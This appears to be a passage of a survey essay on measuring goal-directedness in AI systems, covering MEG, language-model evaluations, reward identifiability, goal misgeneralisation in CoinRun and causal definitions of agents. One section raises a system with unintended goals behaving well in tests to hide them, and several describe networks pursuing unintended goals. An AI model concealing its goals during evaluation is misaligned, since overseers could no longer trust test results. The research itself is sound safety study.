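The rock may be a poor counterexample to this method, since "it stays where it is" describes a very simple device. A better one is a recording of a grandmaster's moves, played back against an opponent who happens to make the same replies as in the original game. The hypothesis that the recording wants to win would predict its moves well, and no short mechanical rule would. The mistake would become obvious as soon as the opponent played something new. Kenton and colleagues base their definition on this kind of difference, and ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

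### Scoring a policy against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but drops the comparison with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

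To calculate MEG, we need to know what behaviour a utility function predicts. Assuming perfect optimisation would be too strict, because a system can pursue a goal and make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a policy could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

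m(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]), summed over all options d′

Here s is what the system observes, d is an option, and E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from that option. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(D | s) − ln(1/n) ) ], summed over decisions D

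In this formula, π is the system's actual policy and n is the number of options in each decision. The term ln(1/n) is the score for guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and can see which side has the cheese. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time.

1. The best-fitting β is the one that also gives the correct side a probability of 0.9. This is ln 3, or about 1.10.
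2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under that prediction is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325.
3. Guessing at random would score ln 0.5 = −0.693.
4. MEG is the difference, about 0.37 nats.

For the same case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that is right 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that is always right. The score measures evidence, so it adds up over decisions. Ten independent choices by the mouse that is right 90% of the time would score about 3.7 in total, which corresponds to odds of roughly 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over chance.

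MEG has several attractive properties. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the units are arbitrary. A policy that chooses at random scores zero, as does any system that can't affect the outcome, even if the outcome seems to suit it. Less intuitively, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because systematic failure is as unlikely to be an accident as systematic success. MacDermott and colleagues note that such policies could be given a negative score instead.

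If we don't know the utility function, we can search a class of them and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues measured both this highest score and the score for the environment's own reward on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a system must reach one corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They first tested policies that acted at random a set fraction of the time. When this fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and at 0.9 it was close to zero. The highest score for any utility function in the class was 26.1 at a fraction of 0.1, 2.9 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9.

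They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was trying. But when no utility function was specified in advance, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for. An observer looking for the most predictive goal would therefore have inferred one that differed from the training objective.

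The experiment also shows why the observer's choice of outcomes matters. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a utility function that gives the highest utility to exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model on the text it writes. Leaving out an outcome can make the score too low. Suppose a robot arm is instructed to move a block left half of the time and right the other half. A utility function that depends only on where the block ends up can't predict the arm's behaviour better than chance, so the score is zero. If the utility function can also depend on the instruction, a perfectly obedient arm scores 0.69 per decision. MacDermott and colleagues say that the variables must include the instruction for any goal-conditioned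 system.

MEG handles very short behaviours better than the agents-and-devices method, since even one binary choice can score up to 0.69. But it doesn't solve the problem of accidental success. If we describe the rock as having two possible positions, in the pipe and beside it, and choose a utility function that favours a dry drain, the rock scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If we instead describe the rock as having no alternative position, its maximum score is ln 1, which is zero. MEG includes no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

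The lack of a rival mechanical hypothesis causes a similar problem. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the highest score possible for its two options, though a simple rule predicts it equally well. AlexNet has 1,000 options, so if we count a correct label as the outcome, a flawless version would score ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, for every photograph. This is about ten times the perfect mouse's score, partly because AlexNet has more ways to go wrong, so it would be odd to conclude that the classifier is ten times as goal-directed.

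MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They describe MEG as the evidence of a goal that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't prove there is no goal. MEG also measures behaviour only in the situations a system meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. The experiments in the paper ran on a laptop, but calculating MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

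### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can score badly on MEG because it doesn't pursue the goal or because it isn't good enough to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

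GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

All three results are averages. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly. As an invented example, suppose a model has to build a tower from two blocks. Random pairs would average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

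The hard part is finding out what a model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into smaller ones, and tested the model on each part separately. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading contained random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

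- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers as well. The environment replaces one action in five with a random one, and one update in five contains an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined task: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

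For information gathering, the researchers asked each model to estimate only the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it believes are tallest. The average height of that builder's towers is the height the model could have achieved. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting, and ran every model 30 times on each task and part.

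They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. The models mainly failed by measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without doing so.

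Goal-directedness also differed from skill. No model performed the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower on goal-directedness because they were nearly perfect builders in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task.

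The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a task in which a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Encouragement made only a moderate difference. On the information-gathering task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did far less than its abilities allowed.

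Worse performance in long conversations doesn't fully explain the gap. When the researchers led the Gemini models through all the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they organised the same work themselves. Poor planning is another possible explanation. According to the logs, the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

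The most important possible explanation for the low scores here is that the models were pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring after one reading may be putting that training objective ahead of the goal in its prompt. If so, its low score results from a conflict between goals and doesn't show that it lacks them.

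A high score doesn't show that a system is an agent either. A pocket calculator would score 1, because it uses its full ability whenever someone enters a sum. The score measures how fully a system uses its abilities towards a goal, but we need other grounds for saying that the system has a goal. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether language models are best understood as agents.

A system can also score low because it misunderstands its situation. Someone who walks the wrong way to the station may be trying hard to get there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model saw a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and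 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

A key in the grid did affect the model. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. We can therefore predict this model's behaviour well by assuming that it wants to reach the goal square, and better by assuming that it is also drawn to keys.

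The researchers then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, recorded before the model began to reason about its move. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

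This is suggestive but not conclusive. Because there are only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers attribute this to the probe having to name a single square for the goal when the model's own information was vaguer. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They say they have not established a causal link between the map and the moves.

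Arghal and colleagues have another reason for looking inside a system. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could behave well in a test because doing so served those goals. Even careful scoring of its behaviour would then lead to the wrong conclusion about its goals. Their grid experiments don't address this problem, since nothing in them gave the model a reason to hide its goals.

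## Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Even a system that hides nothing can leave an observer unsure what it is after. Suppose a man walks to the station at eight every morning. He may want to catch a train, buy a newspaper or talk to the newspaper seller, and if he always does all three, his walks won't tell us which. The general argument goes like this:

1. Many different goals fit any finite record of a system's behaviour.
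2. The record doesn't choose among the goals that fit it.
3. So a system's behaviour alone doesn't fix its goal.

The second premise is close to trivial. The disputes are about how many goals still fit the record as it grows, and what an observer may reasonably assume beyond the record. The argument doesn't show that the man isn't an agent, because we can be confident that he wants something at the station without knowing what it is.

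### Rewards that explain the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning makes the first premise precise. It reverses the usual problem by starting with a policy, often a human expert's, and looking for a reward that would make that policy the best one. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that far too many rewards qualify.

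The simplest reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then has a return of zero, so all policies are tied for best, including the one we observed.

The zero-reward example is partly a trick. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that it works only if a system may avoid actions that are just as good as the ones it takes. If the system takes every best action at least occasionally, the actions it never takes must be worse, and a reward of zero can't explain that. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the example has misled people into thinking rewards can never be identified. Under the maximum entropy assumption, which MEG also uses, a system with a reward of zero would act at random, so a reward of zero fits hardly any behaviour we would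 want to explain.

Another kind of ambiguity is harder to remove. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and finishes in the street. It can leave directly by the front door, or go through the kitchen and leave by the back door. It can also wait in the kitchen. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall and the street.

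| Move | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to street | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Waiting in the kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Kitchen to street | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |

Under the original reward, leaving directly has a return of 1 and going through the kitchen has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Under the changed reward, the returns are 1 and 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8. The best policy is therefore the same in both cases, even though someone who read the robot's desires off the last column would say that it loves entering the kitchen and hates leaving it.

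The two returns agree because each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot's actions can't affect that. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a potential term never changes the best policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that adding a constant is safe only if the system can't affect how long an episode lasts. If we add 1 to every original reward in the example, the robot does best to wait in the kitchen forever, for a return of 10, because leaving would bring only 3.7.

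The maximum entropy assumption doesn't remove this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out what an observer can recover under that assumption. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) summarises their result, an observer can know exactly how the environment works, how the system discounts later rewards and how probable each of its actions is, and still identify the reward only up to a potential.

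The same moves are best under both rewards in this house, but the rewards express different goals, because different moves could be best in another house. Suppose each reward depends on which door the robot takes, and a builder bricks up the kitchen so that its door from the hall now opens onto the street. The original reward still gives 0 for that door and 1 for the front door, so the robot should take the front door. The changed reward gives 9 and 1, so the robot should take the old kitchen door.

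### Choosing what the system faces

If two goals would lead to different behaviour in a different house, an observer can build that house to tell them apart. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this approach with a person who has the same private reward in every task, and an observer who can choose the tasks and add a known reward to each state.

Suppose the person values being in the kitchen at an unknown number between −1 and 1, relative to the hall, which the observer sets at 0. In each task she can stay in the kitchen or move to the hall for good. With no fine, she stays, so the kitchen is worth at least 0 to her. When the observer fines her 0.5 for each step in the kitchen, she leaves, so it's worth no more than 0.5. When the fine is 0.25, she stays, which narrows the value to between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range, so after ten tasks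 it is about 0.002 wide. The observer can test all the states in the same tasks, so a larger world doesn't require more tasks.

At the end, the only thing the observer still doesn't know is a constant added to the value of every state, and Amin and colleagues prove that no task of the kind they consider, in which the interaction never ends, could reveal it. They regard this ambiguity as a matter of notation, which seems right. So the first premise holds for a fixed set of situations, but the number of goals that fit can shrink greatly when the observer chooses new situations. The observer may not need to choose them very cleverly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward inferred from several environments will carry over to others if the original environments differ enough from one another in how actions lead to new states, even if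 the observer never determines the reward completely.

The problem is harder when the observer can't choose the tasks. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough to imitate the person perfectly, and more demonstrations reveal nothing further about what she wants. Amin and colleagues can still limit how many serious mistakes the observer will make on new tasks, but they can't promise that it will ever learn the reward.

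The method is also unlikely to work on a trained network. Offering a frozen policy extra reward has no effect, because the policy no longer receives rewards. Amin and colleagues say that one can vary only the environment, but they still assume that the person acts optimally for her reward in every task. A network often fails in an unfamiliar environment because it lacks the ability to do well there, and an observer who assumed perfect competence would mistake its errors for preferences.

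### A rational player and an anti-rational one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming she is competent. They describe the person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward and p is her planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R.

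If the planner p can be anything, every reward fits every policy, because we can pair any reward with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Such an explanation is silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't solve the problem with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and give two reasons why Occam's razor fails.

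First, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and is good at choosing moves plays the same moves as one who wants to lose and is equally bad at choosing them. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program that describes the first player makes it describe the second, so the two descriptions are almost the same length, and simplicity gives little reason to prefer either. More observations won't help, since the two players make the same moves in every position.

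Second, the simplest pairs are often implausible. One is the planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Describing these pairs takes little more than describing the policy. A believable account of a person takes more, because it has to specify how far her choices depart from what she wants. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people thought the chocolate was worth would have to include the size of that effect.

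The first argument is a proof, as long as the programming language can express a minus sign briefly. The second is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. They also admit that someone could design a language in which the believable pair had the shortest description.

How much the difference between the two chess players matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Both descriptions predict the next move equally well, so the difference doesn't matter for that purpose. But a coach who mistakenly thought that a player wanted to lose would help her lose. The difference matters a great deal to Armstrong and Mindermann because they are concerned with machines that would infer what people want in order to provide it. Someone who wants to predict what an AI system will do next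 has less reason to worry about mistaking a goal for its opposite, and more reason to worry about goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation so far but different behaviour in the next one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a goal from behaviour, observers need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and add that people must already share some, since they often agree about what others want. Dennett's intentional stance assumes that the system is rational, which rules out the player who wants to lose but consistently plays to win.

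Strictly speaking, this reply concedes the argument, since the goal now follows from behaviour plus an assumption. That matters little, because almost any inference from evidence to something unobserved needs an assumption. A more practical problem is that the assumption can be false of the system being studied. Methods that treat mistakes as random go wrong when a person makes the same mistake every time. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that when an observer doesn't know a fact about the situation, its effect on behaviour can be wrongly attributed to the reward. If a commuter takes the long way round because a bridge is closed, an observer who hasn't heard about the bridge may conclude that she enjoys the drive.

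Observers also tend to start from a list of goals. In *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) infer which simulated agents are working together to stack blocks, and what each team is trying to build. They give a goal-conditioned policy each candidate goal in turn and calculate how likely the policy would be to make the observed moves. Their program finds the best of more than seven million combinations of teams and goals. But the researchers supplied the list of goals, so the program can't choose one that isn't on it, however well that goal would fit the moves. With a trained network, the right goal may be one that nobody thought to list.

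### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on many randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going for the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward, so the network's performance in training could not show which it had learned.

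The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal that training was meant to instil. The reward was for the coin, as the designers intended, but the network learned something else that had always gone along with the coin in training.

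Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with a network trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Many of these successes could be accidental, because a player can easily bump into a coin on its way past. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the network's skill at staying alive. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline, found that their network missed the coin slightly less often than a player that could not see it, so their network may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

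Moving the coin ruled out one goal, but the network might still have been trying to go right or trying to reach the wall. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "go right" was the better description. Choosing new situations in this way rules out candidate goals one at a time. This experiment didn't test whether the network would turn round if the level continued to the left, and there will always be another case like this to test.

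More varied training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Varied training helps in CoinRun because the designers know which two things they need to separate, but it's less help in a setting where nobody has noticed that two things always go together.

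Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without further rewards. Their proprietary method, ACE, compared the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 new ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at an example of each and picked the coin. After more training on that candidate, the network got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%. This is an improvement, but the method's developers ran the test themselves, and the best version still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The test also illustrates how behaviour leaves the goal open, because the training record narrowed the goal to two candidates and a person had to say which was right.

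Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour outside CoinRun. They trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape. In another maze, a network earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the network took detours to collect all of them before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

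Langosco and colleagues anticipated the objection that the CoinRun network has no goal, only a habit of pressing "right". Their formal definition requires that the agent hypothesis from *Agents and Devices* predict the system's behaviour better than the device hypothesis. They compared the two hypotheses on invented paths through a small grid. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a system that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and wandered about when it started elsewhere. So behaviour can be good evidence that a system is pursuing something, even when it has the wrong target.

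But they did this only for the grid, since the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It isn't obvious whether the CoinRun network pursues a goal, because "go right" is as much a mechanical rule, like following a wall, as it is a goal. The best evidence that it does is that, in levels it has never seen, it steers round the monsters and pits it meets and still gets to the same place.

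### Behaviour without any choosing

Even knowing what a system would do in every possible situation might not be enough to identify its goal. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine in 1981 that raises this problem. Its designers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, and the machine replies by looking up what has been said so far and reading out the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person. Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence of its own, since all of its good sense came from the people who wrote the conversations.

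Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to goals. A machine could choose its moves from a table that lists every possible history of observations and, next to each, the move that a determined chess player would make. It would pass any behavioural test we devised, yet it would never compare two moves or consider what either would lead to. If we don't think it wants to win, then wanting to win must involve more than behaving in the right way.

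The usual reply is that no such table could exist. If a system can receive ten different observations at each step, a table for only 100 steps needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So when a machine of ordinary size copes with a great variety of new situations, we can be sure that it isn't looking up stored answers to all of them. The reply addresses that practical worry well, but it doesn't answer Block's argument, because it relies on a fact about what goes on inside machines of ordinary size. Someone who follows Dennett could also accept that the table has beliefs and desires, because attributing them would predict its moves. That position is consistent but hard to find attractive.

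The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo also argues that we should define agency by a system's cognition. He objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that a system maximises one rules out almost nothing. He thinks the intentional stance works well only if we already have a good idea of which goals a system is likely to have, as we do with people and not with enormous neural networks. And a system can be trying to achieve something without taking the best actions for it, which makes its actions alone a poor guide. He proposes six abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

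- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: effects that are distant in space or time can influence its choice.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

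On this view, a calculator has none of these abilities. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. Block's table seems flexible from the outside but doesn't plan, so the definition gives the answer most people want.

Ngo's list is meant to identify systems that might seek power in pursuit of large-scale goals, not to test for minimal agency. A mouse could be an agent without knowing that it is part of the world. He also presents the list as a starting point rather than a complete account. The greater difficulty is finding out whether a system has these abilities. For example, considering many courses of action is something a system does between receiving an input and producing an output. In a neural network, that process is a very large number of multiplications, and it is hard to tell from them whether the network is considering alternatives.

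### Looking for the goal inside

In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues used a training method with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the value of each situation and guides the actor's learning. One would expect the critic to represent what is good, if any part of the system does. Across the 950 images the researchers examined, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no noticeable difference.

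So the critic had also failed to learn about the coin, but it had learned a different substitute from the actor's. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through. An internal state can therefore look very much like a goal without controlling what the system does. An observer who took the critic to contain the system's goal would have predicted that the character would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong in all 114 cases.

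One way to check is to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. Turner and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. The mazes came from the same research as CoinRun, and in training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, each a sort of map of the maze, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly steer the mouse towards squares without cheese by editing this activity.

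The researchers showed that the channels affect where the mouse goes, which is better evidence than the critic provides. This evidence also helps with the first premise. From its behaviour alone, we might describe the mouse as wanting cheese and being bad at finding it, or as wanting the corner and being easily distracted. Turner and colleagues concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the context. The channels give that conclusion some support, since they are a separate mechanism for one of the goals. But editing them gave only partial control over the mouse, because the network seems to store the cheese's position in several places, and editing some of them leaves the others unchanged.

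Language models have been harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of the grid in their model's activity, but they could not establish that it guided the moves. Researchers in both studies also had a good idea of what to look for, because cheese and goal squares are easy to name. If a network had learned to pursue something we have no word for, we would still have to recognise that thing in its activity, even if the activity tracked it perfectly.

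## Agents as systems that adapt when their actions have different effects

Turner and colleagues changed a network's internal activity and observed its behaviour. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged, alter the effects of its actions, and observe whether its behaviour adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022; journal version 2023) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit fits this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that blocks a pipe doesn't fit because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

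The definition in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is meant to help safety researchers who use diagrams of AI systems to work out, before training a system, what it will have an incentive to influence. Their conclusions depend on the diagram being accurate, but the person who draws it has often just assumed which parts are agents.

### A mouse on ice

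A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Unlike the mouse in the MEG example, this one can't tell where the cheese is before it moves.

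A causal graph represents this situation with three variables and two arrows:

choice → position → cheese

Here "cheese" stands for whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second while everything else stays fixed. An experimenter can check for an arrow by intervening, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left.

If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese if it arrives there and the cheese is on the right, or if it slides left and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

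| Ice (p) | Cheese (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |

The advantage of going right is always (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so going right is better when p and q are both above a half or both below it. Moving either probability across a half flips the best choice, and moving the other across as well flips it back. If the ice becomes only a little more slippery, so that p falls to 0.6, the best choice stays the same, and we can't tell whether a mouse that keeps going right adapts.

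The causal graph so far doesn't include p, q or the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the three original variables. Each mechanism variable specifies how its original variable depends on the ones that point to it. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

People who study causes usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The mouse's policy violates this assumption. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse will learn to go left, so the graph needs an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. It also needs one from the ice to the policy. These arrows run from the consequences of the choice to the rule for choosing, but they don't require backwards causation,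 because the mouse plays many times and learns from earlier rounds.

Repetition also explains mechanism interventions, in which the experimenter changes the ice in every round so that the mouse can adapt, then observes what it does once its learning has settled down. An ordinary intervention changes something in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't prepare for it. The experimenter would need to watch infinitely many rounds to know the mouse's policy exactly.

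### Telling goals from means

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as the cheese, but presumably the mouse cares about the ice only because it affects whether it gets the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues define a terminal edge. An edge is an arrow in the graph. For any two variables V and W, an edge from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if it meets both of these conditions:

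1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism under at least one way of cutting W off from the variables it directly affects.
2. V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism under any way of cutting V off from the variables it directly affects.

The experimenter cuts a variable off from the variables it affects by changing their mechanisms so that they no longer respond to it. This change, too, must last long enough for the system to learn about it. The first condition identifies things that matter for their own sake, and the second identifies things that adapt because of their effects.

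The edge from the cheese's mechanism to the policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut and the mouse still responds. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese tends to be.

The edge from the ice fails the first condition because the mouse's position is only a means of getting cheese. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The ice still affects where the mouse goes, but its position no longer affects whether it eats, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

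### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these definitions into a procedure with two stages. In the first, the discovery algorithm draws the graph. For each ordered pair of variables, it fixes all the others by intervention, changes the first variable, and draws an arrow to the second if the second responds. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. The algorithm then makes the cuts needed to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

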